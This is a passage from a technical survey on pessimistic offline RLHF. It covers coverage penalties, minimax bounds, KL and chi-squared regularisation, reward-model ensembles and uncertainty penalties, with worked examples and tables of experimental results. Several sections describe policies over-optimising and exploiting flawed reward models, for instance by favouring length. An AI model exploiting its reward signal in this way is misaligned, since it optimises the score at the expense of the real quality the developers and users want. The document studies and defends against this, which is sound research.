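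4. Return the policy whose lowest value is highest.

With a linear reward, the third step has an exact formula. Let z = E[φ(x, π(x))] − v, the policy's average features minus a fixed reference vector v, whose purpose will become clear below. Under weights θ, the policy's value relative to v is θ·z. Every θ in the ellipse can be written as

θ = θ̂ + (Σ + λI)^(−1/2) u

where u is a vector of length at most f. Substituting this gives

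θ·z = θ̂·z + u · (Σ + λI)^(−1/2) z.

Only the last term depends on u. It is lowest when u has its full length f and points directly away from (Σ + λI)^(−1/2) z. The lowest value is therefore

Ĵ(π) = θ̂·z − f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) z‖,

which is the estimated value minus a coverage penalty. The penalty equals the margin from the earlier example, so the lowest value is 0.48 for an extra unit of detail and −0.15 for an extra unit of humour. An optimistic learner would add the same quantity. (Zhu and colleagues also limit the length of θ. The formula ignores this limit, which can only make it more pessimistic.)

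The evaluator's answers affect θ̂ but not the penalty, which depends on which pairs the evaluator compared. A developer could therefore calculate which policies a dataset will cover before paying anyone to label it.

### Valuing a whole policy at once

A simpler method would subtract a penalty from each response's reward and then average, but this is more pessimistic than the data justify. Suppose a policy makes half its answers one unit funnier and the other half one unit more detailed. The lowest values of the two changes are −0.15 and 0.48, which average about 0.17. But no single reward function in the confidence set gives both of these values, because they come from different weights. The lowest value any one reward function gives the whole policy is 0.30. Xiong and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to show that the penalty for a whole policy is never larger than the average penalty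 for its responses.

The difference is greatest when errors cancel. If a policy makes half its answers a unit funnier and the other half a unit more serious, any error in the weight on humour raises the value of one half by as much as it lowers the value of the other. The policy's average humour doesn't change, so the penalty on the whole policy is zero, while the simpler method subtracts 0.95 from every answer.

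Penalising the whole policy also rewards diversification. In the example, adding humour to a tenth of the answers and detail to the rest has a lowest value of 0.50, slightly better than the 0.48 for adding detail to all of them. But the best response to one prompt then depends on the responses to all the others, so the learner can't optimise each prompt separately.

### Why the method needs a reference vector

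Comparisons only reveal differences in reward, so the learner has to measure each policy's value relative to something. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with the two responses from the first section, which have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). All the comparisons are between these two, so Σ has a 1 for the second feature and zeros elsewhere. If v is zero, the penalty on the response (1, 1) is f multiplied by

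√(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)),

which is about 10 at λ = 0.01 and about 100 at λ = 0.0001. Nearly all of this penalty comes from the unknown weight on the first feature, which both responses share. With v = (1, 0), the features of the other response, z becomes (0, 1) and f is multiplied by slightly less than 1.

Subtracting v lowers every policy's value by the same amount under any one reward, so it does not change which policy is truly best. However, it can change which policy the pessimistic learner chooses. Suppose f = 0.3 and the fit favours (1, 1) by 0.2. With v = (1, 0), the lowest value of (1, 1) is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the learner chooses (1, 0). With v = (1, 1), the lowest value of (1, 0) is −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5, so it chooses (1, 1). The reference vector therefore acts as a default, which the learner abandons only for a policy that is better under every plausible reward.

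Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. Xiong and colleagues use the average features of a known policy, typically the reference policy. That policy then has no penalty, and the learned policy is at least as good as that policy with probability 1 − δ, however poor the data.

### The guarantee and its coverage term

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

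SubOpt(π̂) ≤ 2f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (E[φ(x, π*(x))] − v)‖.

The proof is short. With all values measured relative to v, the loss is

[J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because the learner chose the policy whose lowest value is highest. The last bracket is at most zero because the confidence set contains the true reward, so no policy's lowest value exceeds its true value. This leaves the first bracket, which is the gap between the best policy's true value and its lowest value. The true value is at most one margin above the estimate, and the lowest value is one margin below it, so the gap is at most two margins.

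The norm in the bound is the coverage coefficient. It contains π* but not π̂, so the data must cover the best policy but not every policy the learner might have chosen by mistake. In the example, the coefficient is 1.05 if the best policy adds detail and 3.16 if it adds humour. With f = 0.3, the bound on the learner's loss is 0.63 in the first case and 1.90 in the second. Both bounds shrink with f, at the rate √(d/n). However, f also depends on a constant γ, discussed in a later section, which can make the bound much weaker.

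Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, give an equivalent definition for a finite list of prompts and responses. They consider every possible error in the reward function and calculate

(error in the best policy's value)² / (average squared error in the compared reward differences).

The coverage coefficient is the square root of the largest such ratio. It is high when a reward function can fit nearly all the comparisons and still be badly wrong about the best policy. Ji, Wang and colleagues also note that pessimism is unnecessary when the data cover every response evenly.

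### A case where the plain fit keeps failing

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt and four responses to show that pessimism can be essential. The true weights on the three features are −1, 0.1 and 0.9.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The evaluator compares A with B in n − 1 of the n comparisons and B with C in the remaining one. None of the comparisons includes D, the best response.

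B is worse than C by one point, but under the Bradley–Terry model the evaluator prefers B about 27% of the time. If that happens, the only evidence about the first feature suggests that it is good. The fitted weight is then positive, A or B gets the highest score, and the policy loses at least 1. More comparisons of A with B don't help, because both have the first feature. Zhu and colleagues multiply the 0.26 chance of this mistake by one half, to allow for unlucky answers about A and B, and conclude that the plain fit loses more than 0.1 on average. They state the result for any number of comparisons above 1, although the calculation in their appendix assumes more than 500.

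The pessimistic learner uses the same fitted weights. Because v is set to the features of C, which are all 0, the lowest value of C is exactly 0. As long as the confidence set contains the true reward, the lowest values of A and B can't be above −0.9 and −1, so the learner never picks either. It may pick C at first, for a loss of 0.1, but it switches to D once the comparisons of A with B have shown that the second feature is valuable. The evaluator has never seen D, but D differs from C in the same feature that separates A from B, so D's coverage coefficient is barely above 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n.

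They also simulated the problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. The pessimistic policy's loss shrank towards zero, while the plain fit's policy stayed bad. Yet the error in the fitted weights also shrank when measured by its effect on the compared pairs. The first weight matters in only one of the n comparisons, so an error in it adds less to this measure as n grows.

The construction is extreme because the one comparison that matters becomes a vanishing share of the data. A developer who kept sampling comparisons in the same way would usually collect more of every kind. But a language model can produce so many kinds of response that even a large dataset may contain only one or two comparisons relevant to some of them.

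### The matching lower bound

No other method could improve much on this guarantee in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for any method and any limit Λ ≥ 2 on the coverage coefficient, there is a problem within that limit on which the method loses at least

c · Λ · √(d/n)

where c is a constant, provided d is above 6 and n is large enough. The pessimistic bound has the same form.

The proof uses d/3 prompts, each with a poor response, a good response and a rival to the good one. The evaluator has mostly compared the good response with the poor one. Only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons, or 2% when Λ = 10, are between the rival and the poor response. For each prompt, the rival is slightly better or slightly worse than the good response, but the difference is too small to detect reliably from so few comparisons. Any method will therefore choose wrongly for a substantial share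 of the prompts.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound for the common case where the responses come from a base policy. The bound applies to every method that learns only from comparisons of those responses, including DPO.

### Policies the data do not cover

The guarantee also holds with any other policy in place of π*, so the pessimistic learner does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well. If the data do not cover a much better policy, the learner will probably miss it because it collects no new comparisons.

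Some gaps in the data make reliable learning impossible for any method. Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, consider datasets in which the feature difference between two responses to some prompt cannot be written as a combination of the compared feature differences. They prove that each such problem has a counterpart with the same comparisons but different true weights, and that no algorithm's average loss can approach zero on both, even with unlimited data. In such cases, pessimism only determines the learner's default choice.

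The theory also covers some other kinds of feedback, including rankings. Evaluators often rank several responses at once, and InstructGPT's developers split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that pessimism works with this approach, but that fitting each ranking as a whole gives more precise weights in large samples. In simulations with 4 and 9 responses per ranking, the advantage was larger with 9.

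In tasks with many steps, the method works if the evaluator compares complete trajectories and the learner knows how each action changes the environment. It is harder to apply if the evaluator compares single actions by their long-term consequences, because the fit estimates each action's value assuming all later actions are optimal. This gives no lower bound on the value of policies that act differently later. For nonlinear rewards, the error bound contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data, so neural reward models rely on the approximations in the next section.

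### Pessimism with a KL penalty

So far, the learner has simply maximised the pessimistic value. Xiong and colleagues add the KL penalty that developers use in practice and analyse two versions of pessimism. One penalises the whole policy, choosing π to maximise

θ̂·z − f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) z‖ − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Its loss relative to any other policy is at most twice that policy's coverage penalty, just as without the KL term. The other version subtracts a penalty from each response's reward,

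r̂(x, y) = θ̂·φ(x, y) − f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ(x, y) − v)‖,

and then trains the policy on r̂ as usual. The best policy again multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r̂/β), so small differences in the penalty have large effects. In the example, the penalty is 0.63 larger for humour than for detail. At β = 0.1, this makes the funnier answer about 560 times less likely, relative to the more detailed one, than it would be without pessimism.

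The whole-policy version has the tighter bound, but the per-response version is easier to use because developers can put the adjusted reward straight into their existing training software.

Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as justifying the KL penalty, since the penalty keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. But the KL penalty is a crude substitute for a coverage penalty. If the reference policy is equally likely to write a funnier answer and a more detailed one, the KL penalty treats them the same, even if the evaluator has compared nine times as many pairs that differ in detail as pairs that differ in humor.

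### Faster rates from the KL penalty

The KL penalty can make learning much faster if the loss is measured against the best policy under that penalty. As in the online setting, a reward error of ε then adds only about ε²/β to the loss. Since reward errors shrink as 1/√n, the loss can shrink as 1/n.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, determine almost exactly when this happens. They consider S prompts with A possible responses each, and a learner that observes noisy rewards directly instead of comparisons. C is the coverage ratio, the largest value of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Their algorithm averages the observed rewards for each response, subtracts a penalty that shrinks with the number of observations, and applies the exponential formula. Up to logarithmic factors, its loss is at most

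- SAC/(βn) when β is above √(SAC/n)
- √(SAC/n) when β is below that level.

Suppose SAC = 100 and β = 0.1. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the faster rate begins at about 10,000 observations. After a million observations, the bound is about 0.001, while the slower rate would give 0.01. At β = 0.01, the faster rate does not begin until about a million observations. Ji, Di and colleagues also prove lower bounds that match in both cases, so no algorithm could do much better in the worst case.

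*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) obtained the first rate of this kind for contextual bandits by assuming that the reference policy has good coverage. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) then showed that, with pessimism, the reference policy only needs to cover the best policy, and that some dependence on this coverage is unavoidable. The 2025 paper also extends its analysis to comparisons.

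The same work shows that the dependence on coverage disappears for some stricter penalties, such as the KL penalty with the (u − 1)² term described in the previous section. This is probably because the best policy under such a penalty stays close to the data. The benefit therefore comes partly from comparing the learner with a more cautious policy.

*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) uses pessimism to prove the faster rate for forward KL as well. It notes that methods without pessimism can also achieve this rate under the ordinary KL penalty, but only if the data cover every policy or the bound includes a factor exponential in 1/β. A later section covers these greedy methods.

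### Faster rates when one response is clearly best

The 1/√n rate describes the worst case, in which the best response is only slightly better than the next best. When the gap is larger, the learner still picks the best response despite moderate errors in the reward.

Suppose the evaluator compares only two responses, whose rewards differ by 0.5, and the learner picks whichever wins more often. It picks the wrong one about 0.7% of the time after 100 comparisons, and about three times in ten million after 400. Quadrupling the data reduces the average loss by a factor of about 20,000, while a 1/√n rate would only halve it.

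Chen and Tan generalise this to many prompts and responses with a linear reward. Their method converts the win rate p of each compared pair into an estimated reward difference, log(p/(1 − p)). It then combines these estimates to find differences between responses the evaluator never compared. For example, the difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. When several combinations are possible, the method uses the one that should have the lowest variance. It then picks the response with the highest estimate, without applying pessimism.

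For large enough n, the average loss is at most

exp(−n / (cH)), where H = max V/Δ².

Here c is a constant, Δ is the reward gap between a wrong response and the best one for the same prompt, and V measures how imprecisely the data estimate that gap. The maximum is over all prompts and wrong responses. If 10% of the evaluator's comparisons are directly between a wrong response and the best one, and no other comparisons give information about the gap, V is 10. H is then 40 for a gap of 0.5 and 1,000 for a gap of 0.1. Chen and Tan prove that no algorithm can improve the exponent by more than a constant factor across all problems.

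This success without pessimism is consistent with the four-response example, because Chen and Tan assume that each pair's share of the comparisons stays fixed as the dataset grows. In the four-response example, the share for B and C is only 1/n, so H grows in proportion to n and the bound stops improving.

Pessimistic maximum likelihood does not guarantee that the average loss falls exponentially. Its bound can fail with probability δ, which the developer chooses in advance. An exponential guarantee would require δ to shrink like exp(−n/H), but H depends on the reward gaps, which the developer does not know.

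*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also finds, for neural reward models, that clearer human preferences lead to sharper regret bounds. For language models, however, Chen and Tan's exponential rate may appear only with very large datasets. A model can write thousands of versions of its best answer that differ by only a word or two, with reward gaps close to zero, which makes H enormous. Confusing these versions barely lowers the reward, but the exponential bound becomes small only once there is enough data to distinguish them. The bound is more relevant to a choice from a short list, such as which of five prepared replies to send.

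## Pessimism with neural reward models

The formula for a policy's lowest value relies on a reward that is linear in fixed features, which makes the confidence set an ellipse. Training a neural reward model changes the features as well as the weights on them, so the networks that fit the comparisons don't form an ellipse or any other simple shape. Finding the lowest value they give to even one policy would require training a new network. Treating every parameter as a feature is impractical, because with 7 billion parameters the matrix Σ would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

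Developers therefore use substitutes that lower the learned reward where it seems likely to be wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes the standard demonstration of why these are needed, a 2023 experiment in which Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement. Training a policy on a smaller reward model at first raised the score that the large model gave the policy's responses, but further training lowered it. The score also rises and then falls as N increases in best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses and the smaller reward model picks the one it scores highest. A larger N makes it more likely that the responses include one that the smaller model overrates.

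### Combining several reward models

The simplest substitute for the confidence set is an ensemble. Developers usually combine its scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one pessimistic reward,

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average is over the plausible scores r for a response, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose half the models score a response at 2 and half at 0. The formula gives 0.95 at β = 10, 0.57 at β = 1 and 0.07 at β = 0.1, so it moves from the average towards the lowest score as the KL penalty weakens.

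The variance rule truncates the formula's expansion to the average minus Var/(2β). This gives 0.5 at β = 1, close to the exact value, but −4 at β = 0.1, even though no model scores the response below 0. All three rules also depend on at least one model in the ensemble giving the response a low score, and a handful of networks is a very small sample of the rewards that fit the data.

### Training a reward model against a policy

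Another approach trains the reward model itself to be pessimistic. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, look for the reward function r that solves

min_r max_π { V_r(π) − V_r(π_ref) + w · L(r) }.

Here V_r(π) is the policy's average reward under r, L(r) is the usual logistic loss on the comparisons, and w is a fixed weight. Training moves the policy toward responses that r scores highly, and adjusts r to lower those scores relative to the reference policy's. As in the pessimistic form of VPO, the loss replaces the confidence set, so scores can drop freely only where there are few relevant comparisons.

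Training two networks against each other is often unstable. Xu and colleagues avoid this by using best-of-N selection as the policy, since it requires no training and simply picks the highest-scoring of N responses. Their method, PET, starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats two steps. It picks the highest-scoring of 64 responses to each prompt, then adjusts the reward model to lower the scores of those responses while still fitting the comparisons.

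If the class of reward functions includes the true one, the exact solution does nearly as well as any best-of-N policy that the comparisons cover. The gap shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. But gradient descent may not find the exact solution, and the theorem doesn't apply to policies that reinforcement learning moves further from the reference policy.

Xu and colleagues tested that case anyway, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. A larger language model compared the Pythia model's summaries with ones written by people.

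| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate (%) | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2 | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8 | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training collapsed with the ordinary reward model but not with the pessimistic one. The best policy ended up far from the reference, so a large KL divergence does not by itself indicate over-optimisation. Pessimism could replace the KL penalty here but did not clearly improve on it, and using both did worse than using either alone. The gain was larger in a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the pessimistic method scored 98.3% and PPO with a KL penalty scored 91.8%.

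With best-of-N selection on the summaries, the pessimistic reward led the ordinary reward by 9.8 points at N = 16 but only 2.6 at N = 128. The ordinary reward was still improving at N = 128, so this test did not optimise hard enough to show over-optimisation.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied more pressure, with N up to 512. Their method, caution, reverses a technique that rewards exploring agents for reaching situations they cannot predict. A small network learns to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the language model. Its error should be larger on unusual responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the reward:

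r̂(x, y) − λ ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where T is the reward model's features and P is the small network's prediction of them. The prediction error takes the place of the margin in the linear method. It requires no further human labels and about as much computation as the reward itself.

Yu and colleagues used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They also tested it on harder mathematics problems and on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives each method's percentage of correct answers at its best N and at N = 512.

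| Selection by | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BigBench-Hard, best / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

Optimizing strongly for the reward model's score hurt results in every task, and the penalty reduced the harm. But on the two harder tasks, the best rule picked the most typical response without using the reward model. The penalty could not make up for a badly wrong reward model, and the combined rule still lost 7.5 points on BigBench-Hard.

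Some of the improvement from the penalty may come from favouring the usual format. For a problem about laundry, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first among 1,000 responses, even though it also ignored the required answer format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. For another problem, the penalty moved a short, correct solution from 976th place to first.

How well the error measures uncertainty also depends on the predictor's size and on which features it predicts. Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features about twice as accurately but made selection slightly worse, because they also predicted unusual responses well. Predicting the features of a random network, as the original exploration technique does, worked much worse. With the penalty at 80% of the total weight, accuracy at N = 512 was 74.9%, against 81.0% for the reward model's features. In a simplified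 linear setting, Yu and colleagues prove that caution's advantage over plain best-of-N grows at least as fast as √(log N), under strong conditions on the reward model and predictor.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, also penalise unfamiliar responses, but they first change what the reward model represents. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a list of numbers, s, and calculates the reward from s. Training maximises

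I(s; answer) − b · I(response; s | answer).

The first term keeps information that predicts the evaluator's choice, the second discards other details of the response, and b sets the balance between them. This information bottleneck is meant to stop the reward model from relying on features that happen to accompany good answers, such as length.

The penalty during policy training is a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance,

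√((s − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where μ and S are the mean and covariance of s over the reference policy's responses. A given deviation counts for more in a direction in which those responses hardly vary. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model consistently had large distances. Miao and colleagues therefore also use the share of outliers as a warning to stop training. The statistical test behind that warning assumes that s has a Gaussian distribution.

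Miao and colleagues state that their penalty is equivalent to pessimistic reinforcement learning in the compressed space. It has the same form as the linear coverage penalty, but S measures how much responses vary, while Σ measures which differences evaluators have compared. For a single prompt, the two penalties are equal up to a constant if the reward is linear in s and each comparison pairs two independent responses from the reference policy. The experiments met neither condition, since a small neural network computed the reward from s and the comparisons came from Anthropic datasets whose responses did not come from the reference policy. The equivalence is a reason to try this form of penalty, but it doesn't guarantee that the penalty covers the reward model's errors.

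The table gives results for the full method on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the method's responses with those of policies trained in other ways, and each cell gives the method's percentages of wins, ties and losses.

| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward, no KL penalty | 59.8 / 29.3 / 10.9 | 65.8 / 27.8 / 6.4 |
| Ordinary reward, KL penalty | 66.3 / 24.1 / 9.6 | 42.8 / 41.1 / 16.1 |
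| Ensemble, lowest score | 45.5 / 37.8 / 16.7 | 51.3 / 33.8 / 14.9 |
| InfoRM, no penalty | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 |
| InfoRM, KL penalty | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |

On helpfulness, most of the improvement came from the bottleneck, since adding the distance penalty produced only slightly more wins than losses. The distance penalty mattered more on harmlessness. The KL penalty seems to have made responses safer but less helpful. GPT-4 both identified the exploitative responses and judged the final ones, so any fault that GPT-4 overlooks would not show up in the results.

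### The case for the ordinary KL penalty

Most developers already use a KL penalty, which discourages unfamiliar responses, so extra pessimism has to improve on it. The theoretical case for using the KL penalty alone starts from the exponential formula for the optimal policy under that penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the formula implies that no response can be more than exp(1/β) times as likely as under the reference policy. Comparisons of the reference policy's responses therefore cover every policy the learner could return, to within that factor.

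*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* uses this fact to analyse greedy learners, which fit the reward and train on the estimate with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty. Their loss relative to the best policy under the KL penalty shrinks as 1/n, as it does for pessimistic methods. Online, their regret grows only as log T. In simulations with six responses and β = 1, greedy learners had only slightly more regret than optimistic ones.

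The bound for fixed data contains the constant factor (6/β) · exp(2/β + 1), which is about 120 at β = 1 but about 79 billion at β = 0.1. The bound is therefore too loose to guarantee much under the weak penalties that developers often use.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) proves that if a developer only wants the reward model to rank the best response first, the expected loss from a greedy fit falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. This faster rate, like Chen and Tan's exponential rate, depends on a clear gap between the best response and every alternative, so near-copies of the best response are a problem here too. The result also covers only the top-ranked response, while users receive responses sampled from the whole policy.

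### A chi-squared penalty

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that the KL penalty measures the wrong kind of distance. Suppose a policy moves 1% of its probability to a response that the reference policy produces once in a million times. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, because it depends on the logarithm of the probability ratio. Yet the reward model was almost certainly never trained on such a response.

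The chi-squared penalty uses the ratio itself. Its main quantity is

C = E_π[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

which is 1 for the reference policy and about 101 in this example. Let ε be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on differences between the reference policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in a policy's estimated advantage over the reference is at most ε√C. Since

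ε√C ≤ βC + ε²/(4β),

subtracting βC from the estimated advantage gives a lower bound on the true one, to within ε²/(4β). The penalty is thus a form of pessimism, with C taking the place of the confidence margin. No such argument works for KL, because a policy can have a small KL divergence and a huge C.

Huang and colleagues give an example with one prompt and four responses, where n is the number of comparisons:

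| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Poor | the rest | 0 | 0 |

The data may well contain neither rare response, in which case a learner can easily confuse the two. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the KL solution puts 96% of its probability on the bad response and loses 0.48 compared with always giving the safe one. Adding the chi-squared term to the KL penalty reduces that probability to 0.5% and the loss to about 0.003, even with the same wrong reward. A stronger KL penalty also helps, but the loss is still 0.03 at β = 0.15, which is about the best setting.

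Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). It needs no separate reward model or confidence set, and the data only have to cover the policy it is compared against. They also prove that the pessimistic form of VPO can fail on the four-response example, because its guarantee requires a convexity property that language models lack.

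χPO was tested by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. Lowering β or repeating the training data increases the pressure to fit the learned preferences.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate (%) | DPO win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
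| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

The two methods perform equally well at the usual setting (first row). As the pressure rises, DPO collapses, while χPO declines much less. Xu and colleagues likewise found little difference between well-tuned methods on the same task, with win rates of 40.2% for PPO with a KL penalty, 39.2% for χPO and 38.8% for DPO. The KL penalty is therefore often enough if the developer chooses β well and stops training in time. The chi-squared penalty mainly reduces the harm from mistakes in those choices.

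The chi-squared penalty can also be too cautious because it treats all equally rare responses as equally uncertain, even when other comparisons cover their features. According to Yu and colleagues, an earlier chi-squared method for best-of-N selection prevented the decline at large N but rarely beat ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

Staying close to the reference policy may not help if training later continues online. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that more conservative training on fixed data can make reasoning models exploit a reward model more during later online training.

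### Direct preference optimisation without the data distribution

The guarantee for χPO assumes that the reference policy generated the compared responses, which is often false. The UltraFeedback dataset, for example, contains responses from many language models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outside developers cannot obtain. A response may then be rare under the reference policy but common in the data, or the reverse.

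*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement instead. Its method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one policy on each with a slightly more conservative form of DPO. To save memory, the policies share a base model and differ only in small sets of added weights. The final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of these policies gives it, after a correction that puts the policies on a common scale.

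Suppose there are three members and three possible responses, and ignore the correction:

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Lowest | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

A simple average would give C a probability of 0.30, but PEPO gives it only 0.18 because the members disagree about it.

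A language model has too many possible responses for PEPO to calculate the final column. PEPO instead samples a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest value any member gives it divided by the sampled member's own value. In the example, this takes 1.8 attempts on average. If the lowest values added up to 0.01, it would take 100 attempts, so generation becomes slow where the members disagree. A faster version makes an approximate correction at each word or word fragment.

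Separate data matter because they make the members' sampling errors independent. If each of five members is equally likely to overrate or underrate a response, all five overrate it only about 3% of the time. Adding members makes this rarer but leaves less data for each, so the best ensemble is the smallest one that is reliably pessimistic.

Barla and colleagues prove that, as with χPO, the data only need to cover the policy PEPO competes with, and that the learner doesn't need to know who wrote the responses. But the proof treats every prompt and response separately, without generalising between similar ones. In experiments, PEPO consistently improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and it also performed well with a 34-billion-parameter model.

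### Errors that the models share

The calculation for PEPO fails if all five members make the same mistake. Suppose every member overrates a response by 1 because it is long, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The spread between members reflects only the independent errors. Taking the lowest of the five scores subtracts about 0.58 on average, so the response is still overrated by 0.42. If the independent errors were smaller, the members would agree more closely and the rule would subtract less, leaving the response more overrated.

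Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found this problem in real reward models. Ensembles reduced over-optimisation, and did so more when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. But even separately pretrained models shared some errors, which policies learned to exploit. Most ensembles start from one pretrained model because repeating pretraining takes so much compute, and PEPO's members also start from one. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging over more models with a shared bias leads to the policy that is best for the biased reward.

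Distance measures have a related weakness. If the reference policy often writes long answers, such answers are familiar, so caution, the Mahalanobis distance and the chi-squared penalty will hardly penalise them, however much the reward model overrates length. PET can lower the score of a familiar response, but only as far as the comparisons allow. If the longer answer was also the better one in nearly all the comparisons, rewarding length fits the data well, and PET is unlikely to remove that reward. A few comparisons between long, wrong answers and short, correct ones would expose the error, but a learner with fixed data cannot collect them.

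## Trading exploration against safety

A learner that can request new comparisons can correct errors in its reward model, while a pessimistic learner only avoids them. However, someone has to read the responses being compared, and how bad those responses can be depends on the rule that selects them.

### Three rules on one example

Suppose a learner chooses among three responses and models their rewards as independent and normally distributed. The lower and upper ends of each reward's range are one standard deviation below and above its mean.

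| Response | Estimated reward | Standard deviation | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| C | −1.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 | 1.0 |

Pessimism picks A, which has the highest lower end, and optimism picks B, which has the highest upper end. Information seeking works on pairs. The difference between B and C is 1.8, with a standard deviation of √(0.6² + 2.0²) = 2.09. The logistic curve converts the range 1.8 ± 2.09 to a 43% to 98% chance that the evaluator prefers B to C.

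| Pair | Difference in reward | Chance of preferring the first | Variance of that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.2 ± 0.61 | 40% to 69% | 0.019 |
| A and C | 2.0 ± 2.00 | 50% to 98% | 0.062 |
| B and C | 1.8 ± 2.09 | 43% to 98% | 0.072 |

Infomax, which picks the pair with the largest variance, compares B with C.

A pessimistic learner that keeps choosing A may miss a better option, because it gets no evidence about B or C. There is a 37% chance that B is better than A and a 16% chance that C is. When they are better, the average margin is 0.42 for B and 1.05 for C.

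An optimistic learner loses 0.2 on average each time it shows B instead of A, and 0.8 if B's true reward is at the lower end of its interval. Its choice also depends on the margin. It picks A when the margin is below 0.4 standard deviations and C when it is above about 1.3. A 95% confidence interval extends almost two standard deviations each way, so an optimistic learner using that margin would start with C, the response with the lowest expected reward. A pessimistic learner picks A at any margin.

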